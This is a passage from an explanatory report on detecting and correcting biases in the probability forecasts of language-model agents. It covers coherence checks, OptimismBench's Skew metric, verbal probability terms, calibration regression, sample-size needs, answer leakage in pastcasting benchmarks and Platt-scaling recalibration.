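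Andrews and Sarkar found much larger differences between models. They asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events involving a share's return the next day, for 100 combinations of share and date. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning, made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. When the prompt listed all 14 events together, its incoherence almost disappeared. An evaluator should therefore ask the questions separately, as users do. Random variation can't explain much of the incoherence, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs.

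#### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

More coherent forecasters tend to be more accurate. In Andrews and Sarkar's test, the models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score were closely matched (correlation 0.91), although the Brier scores differed little (0.197 to 0.216). Paleka and colleagues found that the overall guaranteed profit a trader could make from a forecaster's inconsistent probabilities correlated with the forecaster's Brier score, at 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions.

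Much of the correlation between coherence and the Brier score may just reflect general ability. The same forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, not much lower than those for coherence. The check on conditional probabilities correlated more strongly, at 0.92 and 0.71. The complement check was unreliable, with a correlation of 0.60 on market questions and −0.36 on news questions.

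Potash's comparison is more useful to someone with a single agent, because it compares answers from the same model. In all seven models, answers with larger gaps between them also tended to be further from the true probability, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. For the same reason, a large gap shows that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the right one.

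### OptimismBench

None of these tests was designed to show whether a model is too hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama built OptimismBench for this purpose. They wrote 60 short scenarios about exams, business, health habits, public policy, work and everyday life. In one, a student has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. The model estimates the chance that the student passes and, separately, the chance that the student doesn't. The score for each scenario, which they call Skew, is

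Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

with both probabilities in percent. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive average as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. By this measure, 14 of the 16 models they tested were optimistic. The table shows half of them, including both extremes.

| Model | Average Skew |
|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-flash | +16.6 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +13.1 |
| Mistral Large | +12.2 |
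| GPT-5.4 | +10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | +4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.7 |

Changing the system prompt or the temperature did not change the direction of the scores, and in a comparison of 17 models in six languages, the choice of model affected the scores far more than the language did. Skew fell to zero on 15 control questions that stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. This rules out a simple failure to understand the scale, but little else, because a model can answer such a question by copying the number or subtracting it from 100.

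Cho and Koshiyama also compared 11 base models, which have learned only to predict text, with chat versions of the same models. Later training lowered Skew in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and raised it in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. It also raised Skew by 53.5 points in a small Gemma model and lowered it by 2.8 points in a Mistral model. The opposite results for Qwen and Llama suggest that the effect depends on how a company trains its models. Some of the comparisons are less reliable because many of the base models' answers were unusable. Only 58% to 63% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models were usable, and 11% of those from the Mistral base model.

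When one favourable or unfavourable sentence was added to a scenario, the estimates for the two versions differed by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This gap isn't necessarily a bias, because the added sentence can be relevant evidence. In one pair of sentences, the founder either had ten years of industry experience or had never run a start-up, and either fact should change the estimate. The scenarios have no outcomes, so nobody can tell whether a gap of 20 points is too large.

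In another test, the prompt warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. This shows that the warning lowered the model's estimates, but not that it removed a third of any optimism. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that it removed about a third of the model's Skew of +10, but an average estimate and a Skew are different quantities. If the average covers the success and failure questions equally, a 3.5-point fall would lower Skew by seven. If it covers only the success questions, the effect on Skew depends on how the failure answers changed.

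#### What Skew measures

The formula for Skew simplifies to

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the result unchanged, so Skew can't distinguish optimism from pessimism:

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 15 | −15 |
| 15 | 70 | −15 |
| 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 95 | 0 |
| 60 | 55 | +15 |
| 55 | 60 | +15 |

The first row is Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic on their scale. A model that gave every start-up a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of failure would be far too optimistic but would score zero.

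Suppose a model overestimates success by a points and failure by b points. The true probabilities add up to 100, so Skew equals a + b. A model biased towards success overestimates success and underestimates failure, so a is positive, b is negative, and they cancel out. Skew therefore measures whether a model overestimates or underestimates whichever event the question names.

The averages that Cho and Koshiyama report for six models show how much this matters. The last column is calculated from their figures.

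| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

GPT-5.4 counts as optimistic although it gives failure a slightly higher probability than success. Gemini Pro 3.1 also counts as optimistic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as pessimistic, but Gemini's probabilities lean further towards failure than Claude's. Cho and Koshiyama recognise part of the problem when they describe GPT-5.4-mini's score as joint inflation and not directional optimism. The last column is a better guide to which models are more optimistic than others, but it can't show which are too optimistic, because that depends on how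 often people in such situations succeed.

Similar deviations appear when neither answer is good or bad news. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked models for the probability that a label, such as "neutral", applied to a pair of sentences or a medical abstract, and then for the probability that it did not. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the two probabilities summed to 105.4% on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was also 105.4% when the model wrote out its probabilities, but 73.6% when the researchers read them from its first word. A preference for good outcomes can't explain these results.

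Skew is still useful as a measure of how much a model overestimates the chance of whichever event it is asked about, which 14 of the 16 models tend to do. A user who always asks for the chance of adoption would get estimates that make adoption look too likely, while one who always asks for the chance of a delay would get estimates that make it look too unlikely. If the drone agent adds eight points to whatever it is asked about, it gives 38% for adoption and 78% for no adoption. These sum to 116%, so the test detects the bias. If the agent instead relies too heavily on official timetables, it gives 38% and 62%. These sum to 100%, so it passes the test even though its adoption forecast has the same error.

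A model's lean on one kind of question also does not necessarily carry over to others. In a small trial with seven models, Cho and Koshiyama applied the same formula to ratings of how strongly each model would recommend acting or not acting. Six of the seven scored below zero, although all seven had scored above zero on probabilities.

### From words to numbers

Bias can also enter when one part of a research system describes a chance in words and another turns the words into a number. Suppose the law firm's note calls adoption by June "possible". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on this word and ten other expressions, and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with about 37% for people. If the lawyer meant 37% and an agent reads the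 word as 51%, the agent's estimate is 14 points too high even though it quotes the note correctly.

"Possible" is an extreme case, and people don't agree on it either. Some take it to mean a chance close to zero, and others a chance close to 50%. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For most of the others, including "unlikely" and "improbable", they gave somewhat higher numbers than people. The excess may be larger for negative words than for positive ones, but the difference was only about two points and could be due to chance.

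The direction of the resulting bias depends on how the summary is phrased. If a model assigns too high a probability to "unlikely", then "adoption by June is unlikely" raises its estimate for adoption, while "a delay is unlikely" raises its estimate for a delay. A system whose summaries usually describe the event in the user's question, rather than its opposite, will therefore be biased towards yes.

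Coherence tests don't catch this error. The average numbers that people give for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%. The models are more coherent than people, but they need to interpret a summary's words as its author meant them, and a model that makes its numbers add up can move further from that meaning. Petridis and colleagues also note that one can't tell from the sum which of the two words a model misreads.

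Models also make errors in the opposite step, turning numbers into words. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, showed nine models 100 sample predictions of an event's probability. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was. They usually chose the same phrase when they saw the same data again, but they didn't always choose a stronger phrase for a higher probability. They were worse at describing certainty, and giving them the exact summary statistics did not solve the problem.

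Most of the nine were small models, and the scoring may exaggerate their difficulty with certainty. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about seven points, so a sensible writer might never need the phrase "completely uncertain". A model still lost marks for leaving phrases unused. A research agent can avoid both steps by keeping any number it finds in its notes. When the source gives only a word, the agent can quote it so a reader can see where the number came from.

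### Coherent forecasts can still be wrong

A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes both the complement check and the scenario-average check. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can guarantee a profit against this forecaster, because all of the forecaster's answers would be correct in one possible outcome, however absurd.

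In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) measured how much error a coherence test can miss, using small artificial worlds in which the correct probability can be calculated. In one case, the correct probability was 69.4%. Jev gave 84% when asked a yes-or-no question and 97% when asked to choose between two options. The answers are 13 points apart, so their average error must be at least half that, 6.5 points. The actual average error was 21.1 points, because both answers were too high. Across the systems tested, disagreement between the paired answers revealed only 11% to 52% of the average error.

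Making answers coherent doesn't necessarily make them accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to fit particular coherence rules, the forecasts fitted those rules better but did not reliably become more accurate.

#### Questions that resolve decades away

For long-range questions, coherence tests may be the only direct check available for years. Paleka and colleagues created 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by or in 2028. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a share's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was between 0.70% and 0.80% of the stake, compared with 0.21% for GPT-OSS-120B's next-day forecasts. They could calculate this profit immediately, but would have to wait ten years for a Brier score on the longest forecasts.

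FutureSearch's agent gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. An evaluator could test whether the agent's estimates are coherent by asking it separately about 2035 and 2050, about a fall of a third instead of a half, and about the chance that the rate won't halve. If the agent gave 5% for 2050, the evaluator would already know that at least one of the two answers is wrong by at least one percentage point. Answers of 4% for 2035, 7% for 2040 and 12% for 2050 would pass, but so would 24%, 37% and 52%, and no coherence test can show which set is closer to the truth.

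## Detecting biased probabilities from resolved questions

Once the drone deadline and a few hundred others like it have passed, an evaluator can compare the agent's probabilities with what happened. This exposes errors that coherence tests can't, such as a systematic bias in probabilities that still add up to 100%. The comparison requires many resolved questions, and the result means little if the agent could have seen the answers.

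### Three tests for a lean

The simplest test is the average signed error (stated probability minus outcome) with a confidence interval. For N independent questions, the 95% interval is

average signed error ± 1.96 × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the signed errors, typically about 0.4. If an agent's average is +0.08, the interval runs from −0.03 to +0.19 after 50 questions, which is compatible with no lean at all, and from +0.04 to +0.12 after 400.

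An agent can have a positive average signed error without favouring "yes". Suppose it gives 20% to 80 questions, of which 8 resolve yes, and 80% to another 20, of which 18 resolve yes. All its forecasts are ten points too close to 50%, but its average signed error is +0.06 because most of the questions resolve no.

A calibration curve can show the difference. For each bin of forecasts, it plots the share of events that happened against the average stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line, and a lean towards yes puts the whole curve below it. An overconfident agent's curve is below the diagonal for high probabilities and above it for low ones. An underconfident agent's curve is the reverse. On its public chart, FutureSearch (2026) labels everything above the line underconfident and everything below it overconfident, but these labels are right only for forecasts over 50%.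 If events given 10% happen 20% of the time, the point is above the line, yet the agent was too confident that they wouldn't happen. Small bins are unreliable. With 20 forecasts of 30%, chance alone typically moves the observed share by ten points.

A logistic regression needs no bins, because it fits one equation to all the forecasts:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = α + β × ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the stated probability and q is the actual chance of the event. The log-odds of p, ln(p / (1 − p)), is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The evaluator finds the intercept α and slope β that best fit the outcomes. A negative intercept shows that the stated probabilities lean towards yes, and a positive intercept shows that they lean towards no. A slope below 1 shows overconfidence, and a slope above 1 shows underconfidence.

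| Agent | α | β | Actual chance when it states 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Leans towards yes | −0.5 | 1 | 6% | 38% | 85% |
| Overconfident | 0 | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Underconfident | 0 | 1.5 | 4% | 50% | 96% |

For the cautious agent with the average of +0.06, the regression gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of about 1.6, so it correctly shows underconfidence and no lean. Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator has to replace them before fitting the regression, for example with 1% and 99%.

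### How many questions the tests need

For the average signed error, the number of independent questions needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / lean²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a lean that exists (80% power). The variance of the signed errors equals the Brier score minus the square of their average, so a variance of 0.16 is realistic for a fairly good forecaster. For a five-point lean, N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.16 / 0.05², or about 500 resolved questions.

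| Lean | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 125 |
| 5 points | 500 |
| 3 points | 1,400 |
| 2 points | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 12,500 |

Few forecasters have answered that many questions. The Good Judgment Project, a well-known forecasting tournament, resolved about 500 in four years, according to FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves*. Comparing the accuracy of similar agents also takes many questions. FutureSearch gave nine agents the same 1,430 questions and could statistically separate only 22 of the 36 pairs.

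Related questions count for fewer. If an election delays all the ministry's work, ten questions about ten of its draft rules may all resolve no, and the agent's errors will all be positive. They are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The formula for the number of independent votes on a panel of judges works here too. For groups of m questions whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

effective questions = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

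If 500 questions fall into groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, they provide about as much information as 135 independent questions, which is 500 divided by 3.7 (1 + 9 × 0.3). The evaluator would need 1,850 questions grouped this way to match 500 independent ones. A confidence interval calculated as if the questions were independent is too narrow. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole groups of questions instead of single questions.

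### A lean towards yes in three older models

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three models for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025 on the forecasting website Metaculus. On average, all three overestimated the chance of yes. The intervals below are calculated from Spiro's averages and Brier scores, assuming the questions are independent.

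| Forecaster | Average signed error | 95% interval | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.118 | +0.08 to +0.15 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.071 | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.161 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.140 | +0.11 to +0.17 | 0.182 |
| Metaculus community | – | – | 0.084 |

The lean is unlikely to be due to chance, because even Claude's would be distinguishable from zero if related questions cut the effective sample to about 120. Excessive caution is also unlikely to explain it fully, because events that the models put at about 50% usually happened less than half the time. "Lean" is a better description than Spiro's term, "overconfidence", because a 50% forecast shows no confidence in either answer.

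The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro flagged the 154 questions on which all three were right and more than 95% sure. If the models made almost no error on these, their leans on the other 414 questions were larger, at about 16 points for GPT-4o, 10 for Claude and 19 for Gemini. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o's and Claude's published Brier scores imply more error on the flagged questions than Spiro's rule allows. The filter also makes the models look worse, because it removes easy questions that they answered well without having seen the outcome and keeps their confident mistakes.

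The models' errors were strongly correlated, at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for the other two pairs. Spiro concludes that the three act as a single oracle with some noise. Averaging their forecasts would indeed leave a bias of 11 points. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because all forecasters' signed errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. If two forecasters typically miss the true probability by ten points, independently of each other, and randomness in the outcomes has a variance of 0.15, their errors will have a correlation of 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.01) = 0.94.

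The lean also depended on the subject. Averaged over the three models, it was 7 points for geopolitics, 8 for economics, 12 for health, 17 for questions about society and 25 for technology, which had only 24 questions. Before the release of ChatGPT, the Metaculus community's errors followed a similar pattern, and Spiro infers that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This evidence is only suggestive, because there are just five categories and both sets of errors were measured against the same outcomes. A much larger study, described in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that forecasts from human forecasting platforms matched the observed rates well overall but were systematically biased in some important areas.

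### FutureSearch's benchmark and its audit of the worst forecasts

FutureSearch's evidence seems to support the opposite conclusion. In pastcasting, an agent forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only documents from before the outcome. Liptay and colleagues built a pastcasting benchmark, Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), from 1,417 questions, mostly about policy, markets, courts and diplomacy. The questions date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of that year. For each question, agents searched a frozen collection of about 10,000 web pages.

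Liptay and colleagues report a calibration score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The average signed error can't be larger than the square root of this score, so the score limits the size of any bias but doesn't show its direction. The last column is calculated from this limit.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration score | Largest possible average lean |
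|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined forecaster | 0.119 | 0.002 | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 11 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 6 points |

Expert human forecasters then examined 130 of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate forecasts, and the rest were those that did worst compared with FutureSearch's combined forecaster, which draws on several runs and corrections. The experts found significant reasoning errors in only 24 of the 130 and judged most to be high quality.

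FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes a case from this audit in which an agent estimated the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters. It calculated a turnout of 1.34 million, but called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and gave a probability of 25%. More than two million people voted. Two other events also happened after the same agent had described how they could but given them low probabilities: 8% for a United Nations ceasefire resolution and 10% for direct contact between the American and Venezuelan governments.

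The turnout calculation didn't justify near-certainty. If such an estimate is typically off by 10%, a forecast of 1.34 million implies about a 62% chance of passing 1.3 million. An answer of 25% still looks too low, but the reason is open to dispute. No mayoral election had reached 1.3 million votes since 2001, and FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* presents the 25% answer as an example of relying too heavily on the past.

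Other forecasts in the audit were too high. The agent gave a 95% chance that the European Union would amend its Iran sanctions again before the end of 2025, and a 72% chance of a new university strike in Nigeria, but neither happened. It also gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would lose at least 8% of its value, but the peso lost about 5%. FutureSearch lists this forecast as an example of underconfidence, but 85% was too high because the event didn't happen.

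#### Why the worst cases can't show a general lean

An auditor who examines only an agent's worst forecasts can find apparent bias even if the agent is perfectly calibrated. Suppose such an agent gives 10% to 700 questions and 90% to another 300, and 70 events in the first group happen while 30 in the second don't. Those 100 forecasts have the largest errors. The forecast was lower than the outcome in 70 of them, so their average signed error (forecast minus outcome) is −0.36, and the agent appears to underestimate how likely events are. The average error over all 1,000 questions is zero.

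BTF-2 probably has the same imbalance, since its published scores imply that about 27% of the questions resolved yes. A random sample of forecasts would avoid the problem, but choosing cases by their gap from a better forecaster wouldn't, because that gap also depends on the outcome. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that the audit misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

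#### Do the findings conflict?

Spiro's averages and FutureSearch's cases can both be accurate, because an agent can overestimate most events by a few points and still give far too low a probability to some that happen. Liptay and colleagues also describe a "sag" in the leading agents' calibration curves, like that of human forecasters. If this means that the curves fall below the diagonal, the agents overestimate the probability of yes on BTF-2 as well, though Opus, at least, does so by less than GPT-4o did on Spiro's questions.

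The studies differ in almost everything else. Spiro tested older models without search, gave them a title and some background, and told them to reply with only a number. FutureSearch's agents were newer, did their own research and wrote a rationale. The questions in BTF-2 are weighted towards geopolitics, policy and economics, and Spiro found the smallest leans in geopolitics and economics. Nobody has changed one of these factors at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Spiro's +12 points for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to the lean of a current research agent.

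BTF-3, the newest version of FutureSearch's benchmark, could provide a better test for bias. It has 2,015 yes-or-no questions from late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the best single agent, has a Brier score of 0.116 on them. If the questions were independent, there would be enough of them to detect whether an agent's probabilities were too high or too low by about two percentage points on average. FutureSearch publishes accuracy scores and a calibration chart for the agents, but not their average signed errors.

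### When the agent can see the answer

Pastcasting works only if nothing from after the outcome reaches the agent. Many evaluators rely on a search engine's date filter to ensure this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They asked Google for pages from before each question opened, then had an LLM judge check the pages for later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major clue, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The judge chose the same severity level as human annotators for 76% of documents, so the exact shares are uncertain, but such leakage is clearly common.

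El Lahib and colleagues found four routes for later information:

- **Updated pages.** A database of missile tests first went online in 2017, but its owners kept adding launches until 2023.
- **Related articles.** A 2016 article about North Korea had a box linking to news of a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
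- **Telling silence.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without a war, which answered a question about war by 2024.

On 93 questions, GPT-OSS-120B was much more accurate with documents that contained a major clue or the answer itself (Brier score 0.108) than with clean documents (0.242). The clean documents hardly helped, since the model scored 0.244 with no documents.

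Leaked answers can hide a bias. If an agent finds the answers to 41% of the questions and forecasts those perfectly, an eight-point bias on the rest averages out to 4.7 points over all the questions. Leaks can also make an unbiased agent look biased. Journalists write more about events that happen than about events that don't, so the agent may find more yes answers than no answers. If 30% of questions resolve yes, a well-calibrated agent might give an average of 20% to those that resolve no. If leaks then raise its forecasts to 100% on every question that resolves yes, its average signed error becomes 0.7 × 0.20 = +0.14.

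Frozen copies of web pages block most of these routes, but not the ranking of search results. FutureSearch's system runs a live search and then removes any page that isn't in its frozen collection, so today's ranking may still favour pages that later events made important.

A question's outcome can also be in a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use later information on BTF-2. BTF-3 has newer questions, but Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so FutureSearch checked it for leaked outcomes. The model couldn't name the winners of five events from May 2026, such as the Eurovision Song Contest. Its advantage over other models was no greater on questions that resolved soon after its training ended, and it made fewer near-certain forecasts than most. These checks make it unlikely that the outcomes were in its training data,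 but FutureSearch notes that they can't rule out that a model with more recent general knowledge searches better.

### Bias and overall accuracy

An agent can be among the most accurate and still be systematically biased. If its forecasts are otherwise well calibrated, a uniform bias of five percentage points adds only 0.0025 to its Brier score. That is about the gap on BTF-3 between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models that FutureSearch could not distinguish statistically. Removing bias also doesn't make a weak forecaster strong. Subtracting GPT-4o's average error from its forecasts in Spiro's study would lower its Brier score from 0.183 to 0.169, still twice the Metaculus community's.

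Claims that AI now matches the best human forecasters therefore reveal little about bias. The best-known claim is based on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions that are still open when the forecasters answer, so the answers can't leak. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These values mean that the data can't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't show that accuracy is equal. The institute considers parity more likely than an AI lead.

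#### The 2024 baseline

The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* made their forecasts in a single round in July 2024. The institute states that they and the latest models forecast none of the same questions. It compares them by adjusting scores for question difficulty, and acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time.

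Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. This is a fair objection to a general claim that AI matches superforecasters at their best, but it matters less to a user who wants to know whether an agent forecasts as well as one skilled person in a single sitting.

#### Copied market prices

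Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. For these questions, forecasters see the market price or crowd forecast from ten days before their own forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, so the top systems may just be repeating the market instead of forecasting.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price and none was significantly more accurate. On the benchmark's scale, a constant 50% scores 50, and copying the price would have scored 70.9. The institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

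Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, each in a test without the correction. Dominus considers omitting the correction reasonable because others had singled them out beforehand. That reason is doubtful for Cassi, since the institute had singled it out for its high score on the same benchmark. The evidence on the superforecasters is also limited, because it covers only 57 resolved market questions and they had seen the market prices. Dominus also warns that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying.

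An agent that copies the market's price also copies the market's bias. An evaluator who wants to measure the agent's own bias has to withhold the price and keep the agent from finding it online.

#### Who benefits

Both sides have a commercial interest. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters. FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, writes the questions for its own benchmark and ranks its own system first there. Its results elsewhere are good but more modest: second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament for bots and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench. The forecaster Robert de Neufville thought in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best humans. He considers it close in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), but he works with the AI forecasting company Preseen.

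#### Newer comparisons

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 baseline. No results seem to have appeared by early December, and Alexander was still citing the July finding in November.

Metaculus has more recent human forecasts because professional forecasters and bots answer the same open questions there each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

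## Correcting a detected bias

The logistic regression that reveals a lean also supplies a correction for it. The user fits it to resolved questions, then puts each new probability p through the same equation to get a corrected probability p′:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and a and b are the regression's intercept and slope. Adjusting probabilities with a formula fitted to earlier forecasts and outcomes is called recalibration, and this version is called Platt scaling. If a is positive, it raises every forecast, and if it is negative, it lowers them. If b is above 1, it spreads forecasts away from 50%, and if it is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%.

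| Stated probability | a = 0.4, b = 1 | a = −0.4, b = 1 | a = 0, b = 1.5 | a = 0, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 3% | 1% | 19% |
| 25% | 33% | 18% | 16% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 82% | 67% | 84% | 63% |
| 95% | 97% | 93% | 99% | 81% |

A forecast of 25% has log-odds of −1.10. Adding 0.4 gives −0.70, or 33%, while multiplying by 1.5 gives −1.65, or 16%.

If the drone agent forecasts 38% when the evidence supports 30%, adding a = −0.36 to the log-odds corrects it. The same shift lowers 90% to 86% and 10% to 7%, because a shift in log-odds changes probabilities near 50% the most. Subtracting eight percentage points from every forecast instead would turn 5% into an impossible −3%.

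Averaged forecasts often need a b above 1 because, when several forecasters each know a different reason to expect an event, the average of their forecasts is too cautious. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, calls Platt scaling essential to the system's best performance. It also reports that changes to the prompt were largely ineffective against excessive caution. Warning GPT-5.4 about its optimism likewise had only a limited effect.

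### A disputed gain from 2024

One of the first claims that an AI forecasts better than people depended on recalibration. *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on GPT-4o that searched for news, weighed reasons for and against an event and gave a probability. On 177 resolved Metaculus questions, recalibrating the bot's forecasts with Platt scaling lowered its Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.0952 without recalibration, so the bot beat the crowd only after its own forecasts were recalibrated.

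In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch asks whether the bot would still win if the crowd's forecasts were recalibrated too. FutureSearch sells competing forecasts, but its objection to the word "superhuman" is sound. The objection matters less to someone who only wants the best forecast, since recalibration is a legitimate part of a forecasting system. In any case, 177 questions are too few to show whether a gap of 0.0018 is real.

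Leaked answers were a bigger problem. In the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a commenter showed that an article dated 2022, which the bot's date filter would have let through, contained updates from April 2024. Danny Halawi, who had built an earlier forecasting system, ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions. The bot scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141, a gap about eight times the gain from recalibration.

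Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had made a more modest claim about their own system. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, where it scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149. FutureSearch called the paper by far the best of the four it reviewed, but objected to describing a gap of 0.03 as near human level.

### Asking the question both ways

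A user without any resolved questions can still correct one kind of lean, by asking for the probability of the event and, in a separate session, of its opposite. The corrected forecast is

p′ = (P(yes) + 1 − P(no)) / 2

If the agent gives 35% for yes and 50% for no, the second answer implies 50% for yes, and the average is 42.5%.

This removes any error that affects both answers equally. The drone agent described earlier that adds eight points to every answer (38% and 78%) is corrected to 30%, the right probability. The one that gives too much weight to official timetables (38% and 62%) stays at 38%. In general, if the yes answer is too high by e₁ and the no answer by e₂, the remaining error is (e₁ − e₂) / 2.

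The method works whether the shared error pushes estimates up or down, which is useful because the direction varies between models. Most models in OptimismBench gave a question and its reverse probabilities that summed to more than 100%. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found the opposite in an older model, whose pairs summed to well below 100%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports a related bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions in English and suggests that calibration can often remove it.

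None of these studies measured how much averaging the two framings improves forecasts. Paleka and colleagues' attempts to make forecasts coherent did not reliably make them more accurate, so a user should not expect a large gain.

### Averaging runs and models

Averaging repeated runs removes noise but not bias, as a comparison in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) shows. Models gave probabilities for 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table gives their Brier scores, with averages taken over three runs for Claude and ten for the other models. The last column is for a calibrator described below.

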